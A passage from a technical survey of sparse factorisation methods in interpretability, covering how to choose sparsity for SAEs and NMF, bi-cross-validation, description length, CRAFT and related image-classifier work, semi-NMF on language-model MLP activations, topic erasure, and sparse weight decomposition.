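Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right number of active features for an SAE, and that choosing a wrong number produces wrong features. Plots of error against sparsity can make any number look reasonable.

One experiment used activations generated from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were correlated, and an average of 11 were active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE that used 11 features per input recovered all 50. With 18 per input, it still learned many of them correctly. With 5, every learned feature mixed several true ones. The SAE with 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also restricted to 5 features per input, had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favoured the wrong dictionary, and choosing between the two from a plot of error against sparsity would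 lead to the same mistake.

A small example shows why. Let p and q be perpendicular unit directions. The activation is p on 40% of inputs, p + q on another 40%, and zero on the rest, and the SAE can use only one feature per input. If its feature points along p, it misses q on 40% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the feature points along 0.6p + 0.4q, the squared error is 0.31 when p occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur, which averages to 0.15 over all inputs. With one feature along p and another along p + q, the error would be zero, and this arrangement is called feature absorption.

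In the general argument, the feature for p in a correct dictionary is tilted towards q by a small amount ε. The error then falls in proportion to ε on inputs that contain both p and q but leave room only for p, and rises only in proportion to ε² on all other inputs. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error whenever inputs of the first kind occur.

The proof covers an SAE without bias vectors and predicts a tilt towards q even if p and q are uncorrelated. In the experiments, which used ordinary SAEs with bias vectors, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. This is probably because a bias vector can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so a tilt helps only if the features are correlated.

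Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of columns of W to detect the problem in real networks. This average rises when many features contain part of the same direction. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the correct number of active features. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average rose sharply below about 200 active features, and classifiers restricted to a few SAE features performed best near 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked use fewer than 100.

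The evidence that a very low number of active features causes harm is fairly strong, because the two measures agree and the artificial data show the mechanism. The exact optimum is less certain. On one Gemma layer, the average similarity was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the problem of locating a bend returns. The right number also depends on dictionary size, and on the same artificial data it was 7.6 for an SAE with 25 features. One number may not suit every feature in a dictionary, since at 750 active features some appeared to be active too often and others too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test SAEs with an L1 penalty.

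### Held-out entries

Cross-validation chooses the λ whose factorisation best predicts data not used in the fit. Holding out some columns of V and fitting W to the others does not achieve this, because measuring how well W reconstructs a held-out input requires coefficients fitted to that same input. The reconstruction therefore uses the data it is supposed to predict.

This can be misleading even when the data are pure noise. With 100 neurons and 50 components that point in random directions, fitting 50 coefficients to a held-out column of noise removes half of its variance on average, and with 75 components the fit removes three quarters. If the penalty acts on H, the bias always favours the smallest λ, because weaker penalties let the coefficients follow each held-out column more closely. The bias is milder for a penalty on W with a fixed number of components, because every candidate λ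 then has the same number of coefficients to fit. But if a strong penalty removes whole components, the fit has fewer coefficients and looks worse for that reason alone.

One solution is to hold out individual entries scattered across the matrix, so that the neuron's entries in W and the input's coefficients can both be estimated from the remaining entries. Svante Wold proposed this for the SVD in 1978 and recommended dividing the entries into four to seven groups. The fitting algorithm then has to handle missing entries.

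Owen and Perry avoid missing entries by holding out a rectangular block, a method called *bi-cross-validation*:

1. Choose some neurons and some inputs. Let A be the block of chosen neurons on chosen inputs, B the chosen neurons on the other inputs, C the other neurons on the chosen inputs, and D everything else.
2. Fit D ≈ W_D H_D.
3. Hold H_D fixed and fit the chosen neurons' rows of W to B.
4. Hold W_D fixed and fit the chosen inputs' columns of H to C.
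5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, and compare the product with A.

No step before the comparison uses A. The researcher repeats the process until every entry has been in A once and adds up the squared errors. For example, let V = [2 4; 3 6] and hold out the 2. With one component, D gives w_D h_D = 6, B gives w_A = 4/h_D, and C gives h_A = 3/w_D. The prediction is w_A h_A = (4 × 3)/6 = 2, which is correct.

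Owen and Perry used the method to choose the number of components. In simulations with 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, holding out half the rows and half the columns at a time gave the best number in all 60 cases. They also generated word counts from a model of three topics. Dividing the rows and columns into two or three groups correctly gave three components, while five groups gave four components and an error about 50% higher. Holding out smaller blocks tends to give too many components, and holding out larger ones too few.

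The results were less definite on real data. The method selected 17 components for NMF on 3,778 students' answers to 260 test questions when steps 3 and 4 required nonnegative entries, and 11 when they did not.

The method can also be used to choose λ if steps 2 and 3 include the penalty on W, but it tends to miss localised components. If a component involves three neurons and the block holds out all three, D contains no information about it. With two groups of neurons, all three fall into the same group a quarter of the time, and with ten groups 1% of the time. Owen and Perry suggest multiplying the data by random rotations, which spreads every component over all rows and columns. This works for the SVD, but it would destroy the zeros and signs that sparse and nonnegative factorisations depend on.

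Held-out error also tends to favour a λ that is too small to remove the noise. Suppose the true pattern is (5, 3, 0, 0, 0), and noise gives c = (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The table shows the squared distance between the fitted pattern and the true one. Held-out error estimates this distance up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

| λ | Entries kept | Distance from the true pattern | Distance after refitting |
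|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 18.00 | 9.00 |

Without refitting, the best λ is 0.25, which keeps two noise entries. The smallest λ that removes all the noise, 0.6, shrinks the remaining entries so much that it predicts worse than no penalty. Refitting the nonzero entries before scoring solves this.

### Agreement between random starts

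A penalty that removes the freedom to mix components should make fits from different random starts agree. To test this, a researcher fits the model at each λ from, say, 20 random starts, matches components across runs as Paulo and Belrose did for SAE features, and averages the cosine similarities of the matched components. In a stricter version, called *stability selection*, the researcher fits the model to random halves of the inputs and keeps only the entries of W that are nonzero in most of the fits.

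Agreement between runs is useful only alongside the reconstruction error. Near the upper end of the range for λ, the best fit is a single neuron, and runs that find it agree perfectly. The SVD also gives the same components every time, whether or not they are meaningful.

Runs can also agree on wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary for five features, but allowed an average of only 1.8 active features per input when the data had 2. Training replaced the correct features with mixtures that reflected the correlations in the data, so runs from other starting points could end in similar mixtures.

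Similar scores do not imply similar components. Shafran and colleagues started their factorisation from either random numbers, the SVD or clusters of inputs. They found similar scores on tests of concept detection and of control over the model's output, but did not compare the components.

### Description length

*Minimum description length as an objective function for non-negative matrix factorization* (Squires, Prügel Bennett and Niranjan, 2019) treats the factorisation as a compressed message, which removes the need to choose λ. The message contains W, H and the error matrix E = V − WH, which together are enough to rebuild V to an agreed precision. The best factorisation minimises the message length, L(W) + L(H) + L(E).

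Encoding a value with probability P takes −log₂P bits, so common values take fewer bits than rare ones. Squires and colleagues model the entries of W with one gamma distribution, those of H with another, and those of E with a Gaussian. Their algorithm alternates between taking a gradient step on W and H and re-estimating the distributions.

For example, if the entries of W follow a gamma distribution with shape 1, their density is βe^(−βw). Apart from constants, encoding an entry w then takes βw nats and encoding an error e takes e²/(2σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Multiplying the total by σ² gives half the squared error plus an L1 penalty on W of strength λ = σ²β, and H gets a penalty of the same form. Since 1/β is the average entry of W, λ is the variance of the errors divided by the average entry. If the variance is 1 and the average entry is 2, then λ = 0.5.

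The result still depends on the chosen precision, because the message length depends on the scale of the factors. Doubling W and halving H leaves E unchanged, but once the distributions adjust, each entry of W takes one more bit to encode and each entry of H one fewer. For the 2,429 CBCL photographs of 361 pixels, this shortens the message by 2,068 bits per component. Further doublings would keep shortening it until the entries of H reached the smallest value that the precision allows.

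For an SAE, the message for one input identifies the active features and gives their coefficients. With 32,768 features and 8 bits per coefficient, this takes about 940 bits for 50 active features and 3,350 for 200. Using 200 features shortens the total description only if it shortens the description of the error by more than the extra 2,400 bits, which again depends on the precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues' MDL-SAE method uses description length to choose the dictionary size and the number of active features. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it can compare only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot choose the number of active features for a given dictionary size.

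### Sweeps for sparse autoencoders

An L1 penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly, so researchers usually train a separate SAE for each of several values of the penalty strength λ. For each SAE, they record the number of active features, the share of dead ones, the reconstruction error and the effect on the language model's loss.

To limit dead features, researchers raise λ gradually, which is called *warm-up*. For their JumpReLU SAEs, whose penalty is not an L1 norm, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the penalty strength over the first 100 million tokens and then held it constant, so that the objective did not change for most of training.

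Their artificial data suggest another advantage of warm-up, which moves from many active features to few. An SAE that started with 20 active features and gradually moved down to the correct 11 learned the right features, while one that started with 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Shafran and colleagues ran an unusually large search for SAEs to compare with their own factorisation. They trained small SAEs, with 100 features each, on a total of 14 layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each layer, they combined each of three learning rates with either an L1 strength of 5, 10 or 20 or a TopK limit of 3, 5 or 10. This gave 252 SAEs, and saving 10 checkpoints of each gave 2,520 candidates.

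Weak penalties tended to produce features that were active on too many inputs, while strong ones produced many dead features. Shafran and colleagues found it especially hard to avoid both problems with so few features and so little data, and set the search limits by hand to avoid obvious failures. They then chose checkpoints on held-out sentences by combining the average number of active features with the change in the model's predictions when the SAE's output replaced the activations.

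For Gemma, the sparsity part of this score led them to checkpoints with many dead features, so they used only the change in predictions. Dead features lower the average number of active features, which improves the sparsity part of the score. However, a score based only on predictions does not account for sparsity.

### A procedure for one activation matrix

Suppose V holds the activations of 2,000 MLP neurons on 30,000 tokens, and the goal is to find up to 100 components that each involve few neurons. The L1 penalty then goes on W, the coefficients are nonnegative, and each row of H has unit length.

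1. Set aside a tenth of the documents for the last step.
2. Find the length of the longest row of V. If it is 400, try λ = 200, 100, 50 and so on, halving ten times in all to about 0.4.
3. Fit each λ from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest objective. Refit the nonzero entries without the penalty. Record the error, the number of surviving components and the number of neurons in each. Drop values of λ that remove most components or leave most neurons in every pattern.
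4. Run bi-cross-validation on the remaining values. Divide the tokens into three groups by document, so that neighbouring tokens stay together, and the neurons into ten groups, so that small components are seldom held out whole. This takes 30 fits per value of λ from a single start. Since D has fewer tokens than V, set λ to the same fraction of the longest row of D. Refit before scoring.
5. Find the lowest held-out error, then choose the largest λ whose error is within about one standard error of it, judged from the variation between blocks. If the curve is flat, report the range.
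6. Compare the ten starts at the chosen λ. For each component, report how often a pattern with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 recurs, and treat the others as tentative. The cutoff of 0.9 is a judgement, so check whether 0.8 changes the list.
7. On the documents set aside, hold W fixed and fit the coefficients. Replace the activations with WH inside the network and measure how much its loss rises. Because this step fits new coefficients, use it to check that the components preserve what the network needs, and not to choose how many components to fit.

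## Nonnegative factorisation of activations in image and language models

Researchers first applied nonnegative factorisation to image classifiers, where the ReLU guarantees that the activation matrix V has no negative entries. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, knew of no earlier work that had applied it to the activations of a trained network. They preferred NMF to PCA because principal components can cancel one another, which makes each one hard to interpret.

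### Heat maps from stacked positions

VGG-19, one of the five classifiers they used, has 512 channels in its deepest convolutional layer. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, this layer has a 14 × 14 grid of positions. Each position in each image becomes one column of V, so forty images of this size give a matrix with 512 rows and 7,840 columns. The images can differ in size, and the order of the columns does not affect the fit.

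Each column of W is then a pattern over channels, and the matching row of H has one coefficient for every position in every image. Splitting this row into 40 pieces and reshaping each into a 14 × 14 grid gives 40 heat maps, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the images. Because W has no position axis, an elephant's head can activate the same component wherever it appears, whereas PandA's shared maps require aligned images.

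The objective is the squared reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty, so any zeros come from the nonnegativity constraint and the data. The number of components controls how finely the method divides a picture. On photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of the body. Two components separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated the arms from the legs, and a fourth isolated the beam.

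Collins and colleagues compared the heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects and their parts. They scored each match by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the total area they cover. They tested the method on five small sets of photographs, using one component and a smoothing step that follows edges in the picture. It did at least as well as specialised methods on elephants (76% against 75%) and pyramids (70% against 57%), but much worse on the other three sets, including the Taj Mahal (51% against 91%).

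A larger test used PASCAL-Parts, a collection of photographs with labelled body parts. The researchers fitted three components and named them from the heat maps of five of about 140 images. The table compares the components' intersection over union (IoU) with that of a model trained on part labels.

| Part | NMF | NMF with smoothing | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, head | 40.5% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
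| Cow, neck and torso | 59.5% | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Cow, leg | 21.6% | 24.6% | 31.0% |
| Horse, head | 28.9% | 31.1% | 47.2% |
| Horse, neck and torso | 54.8% | 53.2% | 66.7% |
| Horse, leg | 28.9% | 28.8% | 38.2% |

These are good results for a method that never sees a part label, and a low score does not always mean that a component is meaningless. On motorbikes, two of the three components matched the wheel label, and in the heat maps one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. The scoring also penalises small parts, because Collins and colleagues turned heat maps into masks by keeping roughly the top quarter of a component's values across the image set. If a part fills 5% of the pixels, even a mask that covers all of it cannot score much above 20%.

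### CRAFT and its tests on people

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds V from image crops instead of positions. To explain a class, it collects images that the network assigns to that class, correctly or not, cuts random crops from them, and enlarges each crop to the network's normal input size. Averaging every channel over all positions then gives one column of V per crop. For "chain saw", the crops with the largest coefficients suggested components for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

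CRAFT has no sparsity penalty either. Fel and colleagues expect nonnegativity to make both factors sparse, but averaging over each crop weakens that effect. A channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at every position in the crop, so V has fewer zeros than it would with one column per position. A unique nonnegative factorisation needs zeros in both factors, so CRAFT's components may be less well determined.

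Averaging also discards the location of each component, so the coefficients no longer form a heat map. Fel and colleagues recover the location by working out how each coefficient would change if a pixel changed. For a new image with activations v, the coefficients h minimise ‖v − Wh‖² with no entry below zero. A solver finds them iteratively, so there is no single formula to differentiate. But at the solution, a small change in v normally leaves the zero coefficients at zero, and the positive ones move as in ordinary least squares. If W_S contains only the columns in use and h_S their coefficients, then

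h_S = (W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹W_Sᵀv.

The derivative of h with respect to v follows directly, and backpropagation through the network extends it to the pixels. This technique, *implicit differentiation*, makes it possible to use standard heat-map methods on a component instead of a class.

If a component remains unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. To estimate how much the network relies on a component, CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the remaining layers. A component's *total Sobol index* is the share of the output's variance that remains when all the other components' multipliers are held fixed.

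Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers on new images. The table gives their accuracy divided by the accuracy of participants who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. The three classification tasks were telling huskies from wolves (with a biased classifier), classifying leaves, and telling kit foxes from red foxes.

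| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the first task but was only slightly better than ordinary heat maps on the second. On the third, no method did better than giving people no explanation.

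In a separate experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people saw five crops from one class and tried to pick the one that came from a different component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%. For components from the earlier layer, the experts were right 75% of the time and the others 67%, though only the others' improvement was statistically significant. The crops in a component therefore look alike to people, but this does not show that the network uses the idea people see in them.

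### Coupling pixels, neurons and images

Saini and Papalexakis (2022), in *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, factorised several layers together with the pictures themselves. Let V_l hold the activations of layer l, with one column per image, and let D_c hold the pixel values in colour channel c. Their objective is

Σ_c ‖D_c − P_cH‖² + Σ_l ‖V_l − W_lH‖² + squared L2 penalties on all the factors.

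Every matrix shares the same H, so each component links a set of images to a pattern over neurons in each layer and to a picture in each colour.

The squared L2 penalties do not favour individual zeros, so the main model relies on nonnegativity for its sparsity. Varying the penalty on H from 0.001 to 1 hardly changed which images had similar coefficients. This may be due more to weak penalties than to a robust method, since the penalties on the other factors stayed at 0.0001 and the strengths combine roughly as the square root of their product. Two variants in the appendix impose structure on H, one with a group-sparsity penalty and the other with total variation and a term that discourages overlap between components.

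In a 20-component factorisation of activations from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, one component's strongest classes were tulips, roses and poppies, and another's were willows, maples, pines and oaks. The fit did not use CIFAR-100's broader labels, such as "flowers" and "trees". The components' neuron patterns overlapped less in deeper layers. The pixel patterns are blurrier, because each pixel has its own row and all the images in a component share one picture. The component for mountains, bridges and castles was blue at the top, green in the middle and red towards the bottom.

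Saini and Papalexakis tested the group-sparsity variant by showing CIFAR-100 images to a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One component grouped dolphins, whales and plains. Using TCAV, which measures how a class score changes when activations move in the direction of a concept, they found that this component mattered most for ships, aeroplanes and birds. They suggest that the images share a blue background. Their evidence consists of class labels, TCAV scores and visual comparison with other methods. They did not test the components on people or against outlines of objects.

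### Later work on image classifiers

Later methods kept the NMF step but changed the procedure around it. *FACE* (2025) supplements the squared error with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions from the original activations and its predictions from WH. On three image collections, FACE gave more faithful and sparser explanations than earlier unsupervised methods.

*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) finds components in the same way as CRAFT, uses them as the nodes of a graph, and trains a new classifier on that graph. It chooses between 6 and 16 components with a score that rewards those whose strongest patches come mostly from one class. This score suits a classifier but disfavours components that several classes share.

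A remaining weakness of NMF is that it highlights a region without naming the concept. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) ties each component to a phrase such as "pointy ears" and compares its components with those from CRAFT, FACE and another NMF method on 500 ImageNet classes. In its examples, the named components pick out finer details than the NMF components, which cover coarse regions.

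### Why language models need semi-NMF

Many language models replace the ReLU with smoother functions that can return negative values, and some multiply the result by a second signal of either sign. Ordinary NMF cannot represent negative activations, and setting them to zero would discard part of what the MLP block passes on. Semi-NMF requires only H to be nonnegative, so a component can raise some neurons' activations and lower others', but it can only be added, not subtracted, when reconstructing the activations for an input.

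The constraint on H alone does little to make W sparse, because a zero in V no longer forces zeros in the factors. Shafran and colleagues therefore add an explicit limit on the number of neurons in each component. They work inside the MLP block, where the neurons form a privileged basis, and each round of their algorithm uses two updates:

W ← VHᵀ(HHᵀ + εI)⁻¹

H ← H ∘ √( ([WᵀV]₊ + [WᵀW]₋H) / ([WᵀV]₋ + [WᵀW]₊H) )

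[X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplication (∘), division and the square root act entry by entry. The first update is the least-squares solution for W, with a small constant ε for numerical stability. In the second, the numerator minus the denominator equals WᵀV − WᵀWH, which is positive exactly where a larger coefficient would lower the error. The ratio there is above 1, so the coefficient grows. Coefficients never become negative because every factor in the update is nonnegative.

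For a single component w = (2, −1) and a token with activations (3, 1), the best coefficient is 1. Starting from 0.25, successive updates give 0.5, 0.71 and 0.84, approaching 1. For a token with activations (−1, 3), the product wᵀv is −5, so the numerator is zero and the coefficient becomes zero after one update. Representing the opposite pattern, (−2, 1), would require a separate component.

In every round, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest 1% of entries in each column of W, then scale the rows of H to unit length and adjust W to compensate. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per MLP block, so each component can use at most 143 of them. In GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 neurons, the looser 5% limit allows about 154. Unlike an L1 penalty, the cut does not shrink the entries it keeps. But the least-squares step does not take the limit into account, so the error may not fall in every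 round. In tests on Llama, runs took about 3,300 rounds on average to converge from random starting values and about 1,500 from clusters of inputs.

### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues used a small dataset of 200 sentences. They sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with short descriptions, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components to the MLP activations on these sentences, at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

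GPT-4o-mini then described each component based on the texts where its coefficients were largest. The coefficients come directly from the fit, so the researchers did not need to search for activating text afterwards. Besides the "resonate" component, they found one for words about implementing or establishing something ("enacted curfews") and one for historical documentation ("texts found in the dusty archives").

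For each description, they generated five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the component and the activations on every token, took the highest value in each sentence, and averaged these values within each group. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, so a score of zero means the averages are equal.

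More than three quarters of the components scored above zero. Their scores were comparable to or higher than those of public SAEs trained on the output of the MLP block, which had tens of thousands of features or more. They also scored higher than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences. Scores generally rose with the number of components, but fell at layer 12 of Gemma. Part of the difference from the public SAEs could come from the quality of the descriptions, because the public SAEs' descriptions came from Neuronpedia and those of the new components came from the researchers' own prompt.

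### Steering the output

A component might match a concept in the text without affecting what the model writes. To test for such an effect, Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and amplified one component as the model continued the sentence. They tried seven strengths in both the positive and negative directions, setting each strength to produce a chosen amount of change in the model's predictions. Eight samples per setting gave 112 continuations per component. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two at the component's best strength and sign, so it is low if either score is low.

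The comparison included the public SAEs, the small SAEs chosen from a large search, and a *difference-in-means* direction. This last method needs labelled text because it subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept.

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested, and it often equalled or exceeded difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues attribute the second result to unrelated ideas in the concept sentences, which end up in the difference-in-means average. The scores were still low. On Llama, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 at layer 0 and 0.45 at layer 23, out of a maximum of 2. In early layers the text often expressed the concept but became incoherent.

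For later layers, the researchers described every method's components using the words that each component directly promotes in the output. The test therefore partly checks whether a component has the effect used to describe it. This doesn't obviously favour one method over another, but it makes the test less independent for later layers than for early ones.

### How sparse the components should be

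Shafran and colleagues also factorised Llama's activations with 1%, 5% and 10% of neurons per component. The table gives the average scores at the layers they tested.

| Test | Layer | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 2.99 | 2.60 | 2.51 |
| Detection | 6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Detection | 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Detection | 18 | 2.35 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Detection | 25 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
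| Detection | 31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Steering | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Steering | 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Steering | 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Steering | 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Steering | 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

They describe 1% as optimal on both tests, which is only partly right. It gave the highest steering score at all five layers, but 10% was best for detection at four of the six layers. If each average covers 100 components, those four detection gaps are all within about two standard errors, so it is hard to choose between the settings on detection alone. Steering scores kept rising down to 1%, the sparsest setting tested, so the best value for steering may be lower still.

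### Neurons that weekdays share

The sparse columns of W can show how concepts are related, through the neurons they share. Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to sentences about units of time, marked the strongest neurons in each component, and counted how many each pair of components shared. The components for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons. Saturday and Sunday had more neurons in common with each other than with the other five days, and randomly chosen components overlapped little with any of the seven.

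They then amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and recorded how the *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability, changed for the name of each day of the week. Raising a word's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Only in Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
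| Only in Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Only in Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 (all days) | |

The shared neurons promote all the weekdays, and the exclusive ones mostly select one weekday by suppressing the others. The pattern is clear, but the table has no control group of random neurons, and weekdays are an unusually tidy example.

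To look for such structure more widely, the researchers factorised W again with fewer components, which merges specific patterns into general ones. They applied this to 873 sentences about 50 everyday nouns and their parts or subtypes, and compared each general component (the parent) with the specific components it merges (its children). In Llama, the parent also promoted an average of 46% of the words that its children promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen children. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

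They see this as strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and not just as an artefact of the method. But a parent's neuron pattern is approximately a weighted sum of its children's patterns, so amplifying the parent should promote some of the words its children promote, whatever those children are. A parent made from unrelated children would be a better control. The weekday result is more persuasive because its core group comes from overlaps between separately fitted columns, not from a second factorisation.

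### Limits, and what 2026 has added

All the benchmarks used fewer than 500 components, whereas public SAEs have tens of thousands of features or more. The 200 sentences were written to express 20 chosen concepts, so the fits reveal little about what a layer represents in ordinary text. A language model wrote the sentences, described the components and judged the results. Shafran and colleagues checked 50 of its judgements against human ones and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which supports the judging but not the other two steps. In a survey co-written with Shafran and Geva, Barez and colleagues consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs on small tests and note that large-scale comparisons remain scarce.

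Memory is one obstacle to larger fits, because H has a column for every token and a standard solver stores all of it. An SAE instead predicts the coefficients and can discard them. *DUNE* (2026), a study of polysemantic neurons that used semi-NMF as a baseline, limited the fit to 400,000 tokens to stay within GPU memory. Its semi-NMF puts an L1 penalty on H instead of a limit on W, so the components are sparse over tokens and can be dense over neurons.

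In the same group's next paper, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used semi-NMF to try to remove knowledge of 18 topics, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma and Llama. One method finds semi-NMF components for a topic and removes their directions from the MLP weights. They also factorised the *token embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They kept the largest 1% of coefficients in each row of H, so each component involves few tokens but can involve every embedding coordinate. This fits the earlier point about bases, since no nonlinear function acts on each embedding coordinate separately. They then subtracted the components related to the topic from the embeddings of its tokens.

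The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. A good method brings the score on the erased topic close to 25% and keeps the score on similar topics high. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE features, and RMU fine-tunes it to scramble its representations of the topic.

| Method | Gemma: erased topic | Gemma: similar topics | Llama: erased topic | Llama: similar topics |
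|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| Semi-NMF and embeddings | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |
| CRISP and embeddings | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |

Used alone, semi-NMF erased less than the SAE-based method, CRISP, on both models, so its advantage in steering did not carry over to this task. However, CRISP also retrains the model, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the components. The embedding edits helped every method in the table that was combined with them. Erasure with both semi-NMF and the edits was also harder to undo. After further training on text about the topic, Llama's accuracy rose to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

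*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons at a much larger scale and without a factorisation. It estimates which neurons matter for each of millions of prompts, links neurons that matter together, and splits the resulting network into communities. It counts a community as sufficient for a prompt if the model's predictions stay largely the same after removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. This test is stricter than steering because the community must preserve the predictions without those other neurons. The communities account for a substantial share of the prompts, but many prompts remain unexplained, either because the method misses some groups or because the model's computation on those prompts involves too many neurons.

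## Sparse factors of weight matrices

Most of the factorisations so far describe activations, whereas the components of a weight matrix describe what a layer does to any input.

Let W_net be a layer's weight matrix. It is easier here to give it one row per input coordinate and one column per output coordinate, the transpose of the layout in the introduction, so that a row of input activations x produces the output xW_net. The factorisation is

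W_net ≈ AB.

Component i is column i of A together with row i of B. It takes the dot product of x with its column of A, multiplies its row of B by the result, and adds this to the output. The component depends only on the inputs where its column is nonzero, and changes only the outputs where its row is nonzero. Each nonzero entry is called an *edge*.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) has the same form, but its vectors are generally dense. In the language model GPT-2 Small, the output matrix of an MLP block maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual-stream coordinates, so a dense SVD component has 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 edges. As with activations, sparsity can be used to choose among the many exact factorisations.

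### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make both factors sparse. Their method, SWD, minimises the average over tokens of

‖xW_net − xAB‖², with ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K.

The budget K caps the number of edges. The sparsity level is s = 1 − K/N, where N is the number of entries in W_net, so at s = 0.5 the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix. Counting entries instead of adding up their sizes avoids the shrinkage of an L1 penalty and removes the scaling problem, because rescaling a component does not change the count.

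The error is weighted by the network's activations and equals the trace of (W_net − AB)ᵀG(W_net − AB), where G is the average of xᵀx over activations x from a sample of text. Suppose an output depends on two inputs with weights 1 and 3, and the sparsity budget allows only one of them. If the first input is typically ±10 and the second ±1, dropping the weight of 1 adds 1² × 100 = 100 to the error, while dropping the weight of 3 adds 3² × 1 = 9. Minimising the weighted error therefore keeps the smaller weight, whereas minimising an unweighted error would keep the larger.

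Finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, so SWD uses a heuristic that Boža and Macko (2024), in *Two Sparse Matrices Are Better than One*, developed for compressing networks:

1. Set the square factor to the identity matrix, and the other to a rescaled copy of W_net with its smaller entries removed.
2. Hold B fixed and update A by repeating three operations: solve a least-squares problem that ignores the budget, keep only the largest entries that the budget allows, and adjust a correction term that pulls the two answers together.
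3. Hold A fixed and update B in the same way.
4. After 40 rounds (8 for the larger Qwen models), freeze the zeros and refit the remaining values of one factor.

The second operation in step 2 is called *hard thresholding*.

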